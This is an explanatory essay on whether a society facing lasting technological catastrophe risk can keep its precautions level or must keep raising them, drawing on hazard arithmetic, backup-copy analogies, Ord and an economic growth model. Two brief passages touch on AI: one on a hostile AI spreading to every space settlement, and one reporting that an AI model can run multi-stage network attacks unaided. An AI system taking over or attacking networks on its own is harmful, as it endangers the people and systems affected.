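# Constant or Rising Vigilance Against Lasting Catastrophic Risk From Technology

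## The question and the arithmetic of recurring risk

Some technologies carry a risk of catastrophe that lasts as long as anyone knows how to build them. Nuclear weapons are the oldest example, and engineered pathogens are a newer one. A government can dismantle its warheads or destroy its pathogen cultures, but the knowledge of how to make them remains, so somebody could start again. Philosophers and economists who study such dangers ask what it takes to live with them for a very long time. A society might be able to settle on one level of precaution and keep to it, or it might have to do more in every generation than in the one before.

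In a hypothetical case, a journal prints a workable recipe for a pathogen that could kill most people on Earth, and a hundred laboratories in one country have the equipment to follow it. The government cannot recall the recipe, but it can send an inspector to each laboratory every month. The visits have to continue because an inspection cannot catch an experiment that starts after it. Can the country manage with the inspectors it has, or must it keep hiring more?

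The **hazard rate** is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given period, given that it has not happened before. **Cumulative risk** is the sum of the hazard rates over all periods. It determines the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout, but it is not itself a probability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper on the economics of pausing AI development, gives an example in which a hazard rate of 1% a month for a year adds up to a cumulative risk of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe within the year is only about 11%, because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened in the earlier months. Over long periods the two numbers differ widely, and cumulative risk can exceed 1.

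**Safety effort** means the resources and forgone benefits that a society gives up to lower the hazard rate. For example, in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic model of dangerous technology, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) treat a ban on a risky production process as a sacrifice of consumption, just like spending on pandemic detection. **Vigilance** is safety effort that a society must renew in every period, such as monitoring, inspection, guarding and enforcement. A dike or a vaccine, by contrast, keeps protecting people after the work stops, at least until it wears out.

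### Four things that can stay constant

"Constant vigilance" could mean at least four policies in the laboratory case. At the start, 100 inspectors hold the total hazard at 0.1% a year. A generation later, the economy has doubled and equipment has become cheap enough for 400 laboratories to follow the recipe. The example assumes that an inspector can make one visit a month and costs the same as before, and that the danger from any one laboratory is inversely proportional to how often it is inspected.

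| What the country keeps the same | Inspectors | Share of output | Visits to each laboratory | Hazard per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (Starting point, 100 laboratories) | 100 | 1× | monthly | 0.1% |
| Amount of effort | 100 | 0.5× | every four months | 1.6% |
| Share of output | 200 | 1× | every two months | 0.8% |
| Strictness of the rule | 400 | 2× | monthly | 0.4% |
| Hazard rate | 1,600 | 8× | four a month | 0.1% |

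A minister could defend any of the last four rows as constant vigilance, yet the highest hazard among them is sixteen times the lowest. Keeping the monthly rule looks like constant vigilance to the laboratories, which are inspected as often as before, but like a fourfold increase to the finance ministry. The hazard still quadruples, because there are four times as many laboratories and each is as dangerous as before.

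The exact figures depend on the assumption about visits. If the fourth visit in a month catches less than the first, holding the hazard constant takes more than 1,600 inspectors. The gap between the rows does not depend on that assumption, and it also appears in formal work. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019), an early draft of the economic model mentioned above, finds that spending a fixed share of output on safety keeps risk constant only if a larger economy adds to the danger exactly as fast as to the protection.

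The hazard rate also differs from the other three quantities in that nobody can measure it directly. An auditor can count inspectors, find their share of output in the budget and check whether the monthly visits took place. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on risks to humanity's whole future, explained why the hazard is harder to the interviewer Andy Fitch. People mostly learn by trial and error, but they can't try again after a catastrophe that ends everything, so they have to estimate the probabilities by reasoning from the best available evidence.

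A century without catastrophe is only weak evidence that the hazard is low. The chance of such a century is 99% if the hazard is 1% per century and 83% if it is 1 in 6, so living through one shifts the odds between those two estimates by a factor of only about 1.2 in favor of the lower one. A government that promises to hold the hazard constant can therefore, in practice, only hold someone's estimate of it constant.

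### State risk and transition risk

Inspectors have to keep coming back because the knowledge of how to make a dangerous technology persists. **State risk** is risk that accrues for as long as a dangerous technology exists. **Transition risk**, which some authors call step risk, is risk that people incur in developing a new technology, however long they then keep it. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It illustrates state risk with asteroids. If nobody tries to deflect them, a collision by 2030 is more likely than a collision by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen.

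The pathogen poses both one-time and recurring risks. The first team to follow the recipe takes the one-time risk, because it does not know how contagious the result will be. The risk that a later team will follow it, deliberately or carelessly, recurs every year.

In the model of AI development in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute (2026)*, slower research adds state risk because development spends more months at each level of capability. Transition risk depends on how far development goes, not on how fast.

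For the same reason, stopping all technical progress does not eliminate state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a society that freezes its technology also permanently freezes its hazard rate at some level above zero. They imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then than it is now, but people would have to live through the following century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers again, and if such shocks kept recurring, one of these replays would eventually end badly. In a later version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) observe that much of the literature compares growth with a perfectly safe stagnation, a comparison that fails once any risky technology exists.

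If all the danger lay in transitions, stagnation would look much better, because a society could avoid the next risk by declining the next experiment. The EA Forum entry classes some man-made risks, perhaps most clearly AI, as transition risks, and infers that most of the total risk comes from entering new states. That may well be right for the coming century, but it is less reassuring over longer spans. A limited number of dangerous transitions carries a limited amount of risk, while a state risk with a steady hazard, however small, keeps adding up.

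### The chance of getting through every period

Write $h_1$ for the hazard in the first century, $h_2$ for the second, and so on. A society survives $n$ centuries only if it survives each of them in turn, so its chance is the product

$$S_n = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n).$$

If the hazard is the same number $h$ every time, the chance of surviving $n times$ is $(1-h)^n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows for any $h$ above zero. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008), a mathematical paper on what anything from the data on a hard drive to a civilisation needs to last indefinitely, starts from this result. A subject with a fixed yearly chance of survival below 1 has no chance of surviving for ever, so the yearly chance must rise towards 1.

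Rising towards 1 is not sufficient, however. Provided every $h$ is below 1, the chance of surviving for ever is positive exactly when the sum of the hazards is finite:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} S_n > 0 \quad\text{if and only if}\quad h_1+h_2+h_3+\cdots < \infty.$$

Since $1-h \le e^{-h}$, the product is at most $e^{-(h_1+\cdots+h_n)}$. If the sum of the hazards grows without limit, this bound goes to zero, and so does the chance of survival. If the sum is finite, the hazards eventually stay below one half, where $1-h \ge e^{-2h}$, so the product over all the centuries from then on stays above some positive number. Only finitely many factors come before that, and none of them is zero, so the overall chance of survival stays positive.

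Four examples show how much depends on how fast the hazard declines. In each, the hazard is 1 in 6 in the first century and then follows a different path.

| Hazard in successive centuries | Survival after 10 centuries | After 100 centuries | For ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 … | 16% | 1 in 83 million | 0 |
| 1/6, 1/12, 1/18, 1/24 … | 60% | 41% | 0 |
| 1/6, 1/24, 1/54, 1/96 … | 76% | 75% | 75% |
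| 1/6, 1/12, 1/24, 1/48 … | 70% | 70% | 70% |

When the hazard halves every century, the sum is $1/6 + 1/12 + 1/24 + \cdots = 1/3$, and nearly all the danger is over within the first few centuries. Eubanks converts an endless series of shrinking risks into the number of years at the initial risk that would be equally dangerous, which he calls "years at risk". A risk that halves each period is equivalent to two periods at the initial risk. Two centuries at 1 in 6 give a survival chance of $(5/6)^2$, about 69%. The table shows 70% because it halves the hazard itself, while Eubanks halves the logarithm of the survival probability.

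If the risk per century follows the path 1/6, 1/12, 1/18 and so on, it falls toward zero, but catastrophe is still certain eventually. The risks add up to one sixth of $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + \cdots$, which grows without limit. (The terms 1/3 and 1/4 together exceed one half, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on.) Catastrophe may take a very long time to arrive, since the chance of survival halves only when the number of centuries grows 64-fold, and it is still about 19% after a million years. The average wait is infinite. A chance of survival that tends to zero can therefore be less alarming than it sounds, because this future is much better than one with a steady risk of 1 in 6 per century.

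Trammell and Aschenbrenner find the same boundary in continuous time. If the hazard falls in proportion to $t^{-\kappa}$, where $t$ is time, cumulative risk is finite only if $\kappa$ is greater than 1. In the third row of the table, the hazard falls with the square of the number of centuries, so $\kappa$ is 2 and cumulative risk is finite. Someone living through the early centuries would find it hard to tell which side of the boundary they were on. The path on which the hazard halves each century and the path that ends in certain catastrophe both start with hazards of 1/6 and 1/12, and after ten centuries their chances of survival differ by only ten percentage points.

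If a hazard keeps rising, however slowly, its sum over time is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on growth and extinction risk under advanced AI, includes a case in which the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. Consumption grows exponentially in this case, so the hazard rises by only the same amount each period, but extinction is still certain in the end. The paper also considers a hazard that levels off at a ceiling. Extinction is eventually certain there too, because a hazard that settles at any level above zero has an infinite sum.

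Every technological danger has to decline, not just most of them. If a society drives down the hazard from nuclear weapons and pathogens but leaves some third technology at a steady 1 in 10,000 per century, the sum of the hazard over all future centuries is still infinite. Natural catastrophes also pose a recurring hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that these threaten humanity with extinction at a rate below 1 in 870,000 per year, but they set that risk aside, so "for ever" here means that humanity never falls to a catastrophe of its own making.

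Whether man-made hazards will decline fast enough is a separate question. The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that those who expect such a decline have mostly asserted it rather than argued for it.

### A thousand years or for ever

Nobody plans for infinity, and a finite goal changes what a society can afford. To have a chance $P$ of surviving $n$ centuries at a steady hazard, the hazard can be as high as

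$$h = 1 - P^{1/n}.$$

A society that wants a 90% chance of surviving ten centuries can reach that goal by lowering its hazard to about 1.05% per century and holding it there. For the same chance of surviving a hundred centuries, the steady hazard has to be about 0.105% per century, and for a million years it has to be about 1 in 95,000 per century. In each case the hazards for all the centuries add up to roughly 0.105, so a longer horizon requires a lower hazard in each century. Over an endless horizon, a steady hazard would have to be zero.

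The claim that constant risk means certain doom is true over unlimited time, but it can mislead. A hazard of 1 in 100 trillion per year, with no improvement ever, adds up to about 1% over a trillion years, and few people would call that unsafe. But nobody has proposed a way to get a man-made hazard anywhere near that low. At hazards a society might plausibly reach, the time horizon matters a good deal. Ord considers a risk of 1% per century, which would already be a great achievement, and notes that humanity would then last another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has existed so far.

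Ord calls the better condition **existential security**, in which existential risk, meaning the risk of losing humanity's long-term potential through extinction or something equally permanent, is low and stays low. He asks for a risk budget over the whole future, which requires bringing this century's risk down to a very low level and then continuing to lower it. He doesn't ask for zero risk because he thinks it is impossible and perhaps harmful to pursue. If the risk starts at 1% per century and falls by a tenth each century (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is a little over 90%. If it stays at 1%, the chance of avoiding one for 100 centuries is 37%.

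The formula includes hazards but not effort, so it does not show that a society has to strive harder in every century. The effort needed to keep a hazard at a given level depends on the technology and the safeguards, and it can rise or fall. In the country where the laboratories multiplied, sixteen times as many inspectors were only enough to keep the hazard where it had been. Had the hundred laboratories merged into ten, monthly visits to each would have taken ten inspectors instead of a hundred, and the hazard would also have dropped to a tenth. Ord expects that constant effort could bring a falling risk, since some of what people do now also protects later centuries.

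## Backup copies and accumulated knowledge: when level effort is enough

Computer storage is a small, exact example of steady work making a risk fall over time. Eubanks imagines someone who wants to keep data forever on hard drives that often fail. The owner starts with one drive and adds another in a different place each year. Whenever a drive fails, the owner rebuilds it from a surviving copy, so year $n$ begins with $n$ working drives.

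Suppose each drive has a 50% chance of failing in any year, independently of the others. The data disappear only if every drive fails in the same year. With two drives the chance of that is $1/2 \times 1/2$, and with $n$ drives it is $1/2^n$.

| Year | Drives | Hazard in that year | Survival so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 12.5% | 32.8% |
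| 5 | 5 | 3.1% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1% | 28.9% |

The hazards add up to $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \cdots = 1$. Because the sum is finite, the chance of keeping the data forever is positive, and Eubanks calculates it as 0.289. Nearly all the danger comes in the first few years. An owner who started with ten drives and added one a year would have a 99.8% chance of keeping the data forever.

Even unreliable drives leave some chance of permanent survival. If each fails with probability $q$, the hazards sum to $q/(1-q)$, which is finite for any $q$ below 1. With drives that fail 90% of the time, that chance is only about 1 in 780,000.

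The owner's effort is constant only in the sense that the rule stays the same: each year, add one drive and repair the broken ones. The number of drives to maintain keeps growing, so about 50 fail and need rebuilding in year 100, and about 500 in year 1,000. The cost could still shrink as a share of the owner's income, since an income that rises by a steady percentage eventually grows faster than a collection that gains one drive a year. If the owner instead kept the number fixed at 20, the hazard would stay at about 1 in a million a year. The owner would eventually lose the data, but would have an even chance of keeping them for more than 700,000 years.

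The owner also doesn't need to add a drive every year. If the number of drives in year $n$ is $1 + 2\log_2 n$, rounded up, the hazard falls at least as fast as $1/n^2$, so its sum over all years is finite. The owner then has 21 drives in year 1,000 and 31 in year 32,000. Effort still has to rise without limit, but it can do so extremely slowly.

### When all the copies fail together

All of this depends on the drives failing independently. A **common-cause failure** is one event that defeats several safeguards at once, such as a comet that destroys every drive on the planet. If such an event has a constant probability $\varepsilon$ each year, then however many drives there are,

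$$S_n \le (1-\varepsilon)^n,$$

which goes to zero. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1%, the chance of keeping the data for 1,000 years is at most 37%. By the tenth year, the chance of all ten drives failing separately is already down to about 0.1%, so after that most of the hazard comes from the shared event and further drives hardly help. Eubanks concludes that every shared hazard must itself disappear or keep declining.

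Failures in real storage systems are far from independent. In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, Baker, Shah and colleagues cite a six-month log of every fault among 368 drives at Berkeley, which showed that faults were significantly correlated. One power cut accounted for 22% of machine restarts. They also describe a data centre destroyed in the attacks of September 11, 2001. Its work switched to a backup site across the river, as planned, but chaos in the streets kept staff from reaching the site, and eventually it could not keep running unattended. Copies can also become useless together without physical damage, if they all use the same encryption key and that key is lost.

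In their model, each added copy multiplies the average time until the data are lost by the same factor. For an expensive drive that takes 20 minutes to restore, the factor is about 4 million if faults are independent and the owner notices them at once. With the strongest correlation between faults that they consider, the factor is 10.

Baker and colleagues also quantify the effect of the repair work that Eubanks assumes. Many faults go unnoticed until somebody reads the damaged copy. In their example, data kept in two unchecked copies has a 79% chance of being lost within 50 years. Checking the copies three times a year cuts that to 0.8%, or to 7.8% if one fault makes a second ten times as likely. Most of the copies' value as lasting protection therefore comes from vigilance. Baker and colleagues consider shortage of money the biggest threat to digital archives, because checking stops when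 funding runs out.

### Being many and being smart

Eubanks sees two ways for anything to last. It can be many, like life on Earth, which survives as a great variety of organisms in different places, or it can be smart, like a person or a civilisation that has no copies and must foresee dangers to avoid them.

Eubanks compares the two strategies in a game. Each turn is safe, deadly or neutral, and a player must decide whether to take part or sit out before learning which. Taking part lengthens the player's life only if the turn is safe. Suppose odd-numbered turns are safe, except that odd multiples of 999 are deadly. In a large and varied population, a few players happen to sit out turn 999. They survive and multiply until the next die-off, at turn 2,997. A single player who takes part in every odd-numbered turn dies at turn 999. To survive, that player has to work out each exception beforehand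 from other evidence. He thinks both strategies can work but that being many is more robust.

All of humanity lives on one planet, so a pathogen that spreads everywhere threatens everyone at once. Settling other planets would create backup copies, but Ord warns that this protects only against risks that are independent from planet to planet. War, disease and tyranny could spread between settlements, and he expects a hostile artificial intelligence to reach nearly all of them. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad's work, questions the last example because a sender alone could not transmit such a system to another world. Even imperfect separation would help, as a second data centre does, but it would not remove hazards that the settlements share.

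An intelligent system that lasts indefinitely must be able to replace its parts and revise its rules, because conditions change. Eubanks supposes that it has a "Rule Zero" against destroying itself, but to be certain of keeping that rule, it would have to predict every revision it might make and every revision that might follow. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether the program will eventually stop. Eubanks argues that for the same reason no general method can determine whether a self-modifying system will eventually drop Rule Zero.

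Eubanks then reduces the system's chance of survival by an unknown amount, equal to the probability that a randomly chosen program stops. This step is weak, because a civilisation is not a randomly chosen program. Turing's result also does not rule out checking a particular system, as Eubanks acknowledges. A more modest version of the argument holds up. A society that can change its own rules can also abolish its safeguards, so its politics are a recurring hazard too. Eubanks suggests that a democracy should work as steadily against its own slide into tyranny as against foreign threats.

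### Work that protects later centuries

A civilisation without backup copies has to rely on what it learns. Ord argues in *The Precipice* that level effort can be enough because some of what it learns lasts. Michael Aird (MichaelA) sets out and examines this argument in *What is existential security?* (2020). Ord grants that if each century's risks were completely separate from the next century's, people would seemingly have to work harder and harder to keep reducing them. But he notes that some work reduces risk in many centuries at once, such as understanding the risks better, making civilisation more prudent and patient, and building institutions to manage them. If every century does the same amount of such work and inherits the results of earlier work, risk can fall while effort stays level.

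Ord compares the immediate task to fighting the latest fire and the lasting one to making sure that fire never again poses a serious threat. Aird finds the distinction useful but thinks Ord overstates it by speaking of making failure impossible, since Ord himself expects some risk to remain in every century. He adds that risk doesn't have to fall in every period, provided the overall trend is downward. This is mathematically correct, because if the risks across all centuries add up to a finite total, a few bad centuries won't make that total infinite.

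Ord's other reason for optimism is that the number of new man-made dangers may be limited, because technology might reach a ceiling. This reason is weaker, since the old dangers would remain, and even a steady risk adds up over time. A limit on new dangers would make level effort more manageable, but it is enough only when combined with protection that accumulates.

The list may also be long. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad points out that people who consider today's risk high usually blame powerful new technologies. Future technologies will probably be much more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise.

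Software security is a small case where the list of flaws to fix could plausibly be finite. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that version 150 of the Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said that the defects are finite and that defenders can "finally find them all". A repaired flaw normally stays repaired, so this protection accumulates. But the list is finite only for a given version of the browser, and programmers keep adding code. The Next Web also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute confirmed that the same model can carry out multi-stage network attacks by itself.

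### A stock that lasts and a stock that wears out

A simple illustration shows when Ord's argument works. Let $S$ be the **safety stock**, meaning protection that lasts beyond the period in which people produced it, and let the hazard be

$$h\,e^{-S}.$$

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses this form for AI, with safety knowledge as the stock. Here $h$ is 0.1% a year and never changes, which leaves out any growth in the danger itself. Each year's work adds $\sigma = 0.01$ to the stock, so after $t$ years $S = \sigma t$, and the hazard has fallen by about 1% every year. Cumulative risk over all time is

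$$\int_0^\infty h\,e^{-\sigma t}\,dt = \frac{h}{\sigma} = \frac{0.001}{0.01} = 0.1,$$

and the chance of surviving for ever is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%. The amount of work is the same every year, with no growth in the number of things to maintain.

If the stock also wears out by 2% a year, as a dike does when nobody repairs it, its yearly change is $0.01 - 0.02S$. The losses grow with the stock until, at $S = 0.5$, they equal what a year's work adds. The hazard then settles at $0.1\% \times e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.06% a year.

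| Safety stock | Yearly hazard after 1,000 years | Survival over 1,000 years | Survival over 10,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1% | 37% | 1 in 22,000 |
| Lasts | 1 in 22 million | 90% | 90% |
| Wears out by 2% a year | 0.06% | 54% | 0.2% |

During the first 100 years, the difference in hazard might not seem alarming. After 50 years, the hazard has fallen to 0.061% a year if the stock lasts and to 0.073% if it wears out. But from then on, level effort barely reduces the hazard any further if the stock wears out.

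For a stock that wears out to grow by 0.01 a year, people have to replace what decays as well as add to it. Effort, measured as the amount of new protection produced each year, must triple in the first 100 years and reach 21 times its initial level after 1,000. Likewise, the hard-drive owner has to make more repairs as the collection grows.

A slower increase would be enough. If the stock follows $S = 2\ln(1 + t/100)$, cumulative risk is again 0.1 and the chance of surviving for ever is again about 90%. Effort then starts at twice the level in the table and rises to about ten times the table's level after 1,000 years and about 18 times after 10,000. A society with a growing economy might hardly notice this increase, but the amount of vigilance would still be rising.

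Lasting protection can also fall short if each year's work adds less than the year before, which could happen if researchers make the easiest discoveries first. With $S = \ln(1 + t/100)$, protection never decays, but the hazard eventually falls only in proportion to $1/t$, so its sum over time is infinite.

### What remains when the work stops

Measles involves both kinds of protection. The vaccine still works, so nobody has to invent it again, but immunity in the population needs constant renewal because children are born susceptible. A community needs 95% vaccination to prevent outbreaks, according to experts cited in Gulf News' *Measles is no longer considered 'eliminated' in the US and Mexico*.

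The United States eliminated measles in 2000, meaning the virus no longer spread continuously within the country. For years afterward, the country usually recorded fewer than 200 cases annually. Vaccination among kindergarten children then slipped below 95%. In November 2026 the country lost its elimination status, and HealthDay's *After 26 Years, U.S. Loses Its Measles Elimination Status, Report Says* (2026) counts 5,412 confirmed cases so far that year. Mexico and Bolivia also lost the status. Jarbas Barbosa, director of the Pan American Health Organization, said that elimination "is not a trophy that is won once". Keeping coverage at 95% is constant vigilance in the sense that the rule stays equally strict over time. The knowledge behind the vaccine had not decayed, but that knowledge could not protect children who were never vaccinated.

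Knowledge can also decay. Baker and colleagues describe a large technology company that closed a research laboratory and sent its projects on tape to another one. Few people knew about the tapes and nobody documented their contents, so when researchers later wanted some of the data, no one could tell which tape held it. By contrast, Chinese astronomers of the 12th century BC carved eclipse observations into bone, and about 3,200 years later researchers used them to help estimate the viscosity of the Earth's mantle. The bones needed no budget for power and repairs. But most useful safety knowledge also requires people who understand it, and each generation has to train the next.

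Institutions and civic virtues are the least certain items on Ord's list. Thorstad accepts that international bodies against existential risk might last several centuries, but doubts that they or their successors would last millions of years. He is also sceptical about growing wisdom. For example, a country with 5% of the world's people already has 5% of the world's interest in preventing extinction, so uniting all countries would make prevention at most 20 times as important to decision-makers. Thorstad thinks this is far too little to produce the enormous fall in risk that his opponents need. A twentyfold change would matter more over a shorter horizon. If the hazard itself fell twentyfold, from 0.1% to 0.005% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years would rise from 37% to 95%.

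Some protective work also adds to the danger. Thorstad's example is asteroid deflection. Stockpiling food would help people through an impact, but full protection requires the ability to push a large asteroid off course. Leading writers on existential risk, including Ord, oppose developing that ability because they think the greater risk is that someone could use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth.

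## A growing economy: when the share spent on safety must rise

The safety-stock calculation kept the underlying danger at 0.1% a year for ever. In a growing economy the danger may grow too, as it did when 100 laboratories became 400. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this possibility. In their December 2024 version, every technical advance makes people richer and, unless policy changes, catastrophe more likely. They ask how much a society would choose to give up for safety, and whether that would be enough for it to survive.

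### How the model works

Technology has a single level, $A$, which is the most that people could consume if they gave up nothing for safety. It grows at a steady rate $g$. Society chooses $x$, a number between 0 and 1, which is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. Consumption is therefore

$$C = A\,x.$$

The remaining share, $1-x$, is safety effort. If $A$ is 100 and $x$ is 0.9, people consume 90 and give up 10.

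The yearly hazard is

$$\delta = \bar\delta\,A^{\alpha}x^{\beta},$$

where $\bar\delta$ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent $\alpha$ measures how fast technology adds to the danger while $x$ stays the same. With $\alpha = 1$, doubling $A$ doubles the hazard. The exponent $\beta$ measures how strongly the hazard responds to sacrifice. With $\beta = 2$, cutting $x$ by 10% cuts the hazard by 19%.

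Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that $\alpha$ is above zero, which grants the pessimists' claim that technology is dangerous on balance. They also assume that $\beta$ is above 1, so that each further unit of consumption given up buys less safety than the one before. But the assumption that matters most is that $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$. Replacing $x$ with $C/A$ shows why:

$$\delta = \bar\delta\,\frac{C^{\beta}}{A^{\beta-\alpha}}.$$

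If people hold their consumption fixed and put everything they gain from new technology into safety, the hazard falls only when $\beta$ exceeds $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 3$, $\beta = 2$ and technology growing at 2% a year, consumption would have to fall by 1% a year just to keep the hazard constant. Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard such an endless decline as another way of destroying civilisation.

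All of $1-x$ is vigilance, because none of its protection carries over to the next year. In Gan's model of AI development, by contrast, a year of safety research at its usual share of computing power produces a lasting cut of nearly two thirds in the hazard at any given level of capability.

### Four policies compared

The hazard grows each year by $\alpha g$ plus $\beta$ times the growth rate of $x$. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with $g = 2\%$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$. The table applies those values to a society that starts with a hazard of 0.1% a year and no safety effort. Its last row uses the long-run rates of the policy they calculate to be optimal, as if those rates held from the start.

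| Policy | Change in $x$ per year | Change in consumption | Change in hazard | Share given up after 100 years | Chance of surviving for ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed share | 0 | +2% | +2% | 0% | 0 |
| Fixed hazard | −1% | +1% | 0 | 63% | 0 |
| Fixed consumption | −2% | 0 | −2% | 86% | 95% |
| Optimal path | −1.2% | +0.8% | −0.4% | 70% | 78% |

If a society spends a fixed share on safety, whether 0% or 10%, its hazard grows by 2% a year. At 10%, its safety spending also grows by 2% a year, but that isn't enough to stop the hazard from rising. Holding the hazard constant requires a rising share and still ends in catastrophe, because a constant hazard adds up to infinity over time.

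On the optimal path, the share given up reaches 70% after one century, 91% after two and 97% after three. People still get richer. After a century they consume 2.2 times as much as at the start, compared with 7.4 times if they had given up nothing.

Those seemingly impossible shares depend heavily on $\beta$, and the value of 2 is not an estimate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also derive $\beta$ from a calculation by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who think that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would lower the chance of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85% by at least 0.1 percentage points. If that is right, $\beta$ must be above 86, because $400 billion is only about 0.06% of world consumption over ten years. With $\beta$ at 86, a society could hold the hazard constant for a century by gradually raising the share it spends on safety to about 2.3%.

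Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the calculation only to support diminishing returns, and they don't claim that $\beta$ would stay so high as spending rose. The cheapest measures probably come first. So the share has to rise in either case, but the model doesn't determine whether it rises to a few percent of income or to most of it.

They also try a different hazard formula, based on redundant safeguards. Each unit of consumption carries some risk, and society protects against it with several safeguards that fail independently. In the long run $x$ then shrinks only in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is time, and the hazard falls by 1% a year. The number of safeguards per unit of consumption rises by about the same amount each year, much like the hard-drive owner's collection. Common-cause failures are a weakness here too.

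### Why a richer society gives up more

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model a planner who wants people to be well off, rather than one who sets out to make humanity last. The planner discounts future well-being by 2% a year and sacrifices consumption only when the safety gained is worth it. Aschenbrenner explains the intuition in *Securing posterity* (Works in Progress) by noting that people now sacrifice much more to prevent deaths than they did a century ago, because they are richer and value life more. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this shift a "pivot to safety" and finds such models broadly consistent with the data.

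How strong the shift is depends on $\gamma$, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. An additional unit is worth $C^{-\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 1$, doubling consumption halves the value of the next unit, and with $\gamma = 1.5$ it cuts that value by about 65%. Well-being in a given year is then

$$u(C) = 2\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{C}}\right),$$

on a scale where life at $C = 1$ is barely worth living. Well-being is 1 at $C = 4$ and 1.8 at $C = 100$, and it can never exceed 2. A rich society therefore has little to gain from more consumption and a great deal to lose in a catastrophe.

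Let $v$ be the value of civilisation's whole future. If the planner cuts $x$ by 1%, people lose 1% of $C \times C^{-\gamma}$ in well-being, while the hazard falls by about $\beta$ percent, which is worth 1% of $\beta\delta v$. Once the planner has started to make sacrifices, the best policy keeps the two equal, so

$$\delta = \frac{C^{1-\gamma}}{\beta v}.$$

When $\gamma$ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, so $v$ has one too. In the long run, the hazard falls in proportion to $C^{1-\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 1.5$ and consumption growing at 0.8% a year, it falls by 0.4% a year. The hazards have a finite sum, so survival is possible.

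When $\gamma = 1$, well-being is the logarithm of consumption and rises by the same amount each year without limit. The value of the future rises with it, and the hazard falls only in proportion to $1/t$, which is too slow for its sum over all time to be finite. With the paper's other parameter values, the hazard approaches $1/t$, so a society that reached year 1,000 would have roughly an even chance of reaching year 2,000 and, if it did, roughly an even chance of reaching year 4,000.

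When $\gamma$ is below 1, extra consumption stays so attractive that the planner stops lowering the hazard at some level above zero. At $\gamma = 0.5$, that level is 0.5% a year, so civilisation lasts another 200 years on average.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics. The threshold applies to what this planner would choose, not to what is physically possible. In the model, a society that froze its consumption would have a 95% chance of surviving forever, whatever the value of $\gamma$. A more patient planner, with a discount rate of 1% instead of 2%, would eventually make the hazard about 43% lower at every date, but the hazard would still fall at 0.4% a year.

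Growth matters more, because the planner keeps tightening policy only while people keep getting richer. If technology grew like a power of time, $t^k$, instead of exponentially, survival would require $k > 5$ at these values. If growth stopped, the planner would stop tightening policy and the hazard would stay constant.

### What the 65% rests on

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the optimal path from 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard rises by 2% a year, reaches about 0.1% in 2024, peaks at a little under 0.2% around 2049 and then declines. This is a Kuznets curve, a rise and then fall as incomes grow, which economists often apply to pollution. In the simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance from 2024 onward of never suffering an existential catastrophe of its own making.

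That number is an illustration, not a forecast. The current hazard of 0.1% matches a figure in Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the scale constant partly to make the curve easy to see and to put its peak near 2049.

Most of the simulated risk comes after the hazard peaks. A 65% chance of survival corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.43, of which only about 0.035 builds up between 2024 and the peak. The rest builds up during the decline, when the hazard takes more than 170 years to halve. If the decline took twice as long, the chance of survival would be about 44%. Survival therefore depends mainly on whether governments keep tightening their policies for centuries after the peak.

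In the simulation, the planner also gives up nothing for safety until the hazard peaks, an odd feature that Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge. They remove it by assuming that the first safety measures are extremely effective, so that the share given up rises gradually while the hazard is still climbing. In reality, some spending has already begun. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this a great underestimate of the relevant effort because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures taken mainly against smaller disasters.

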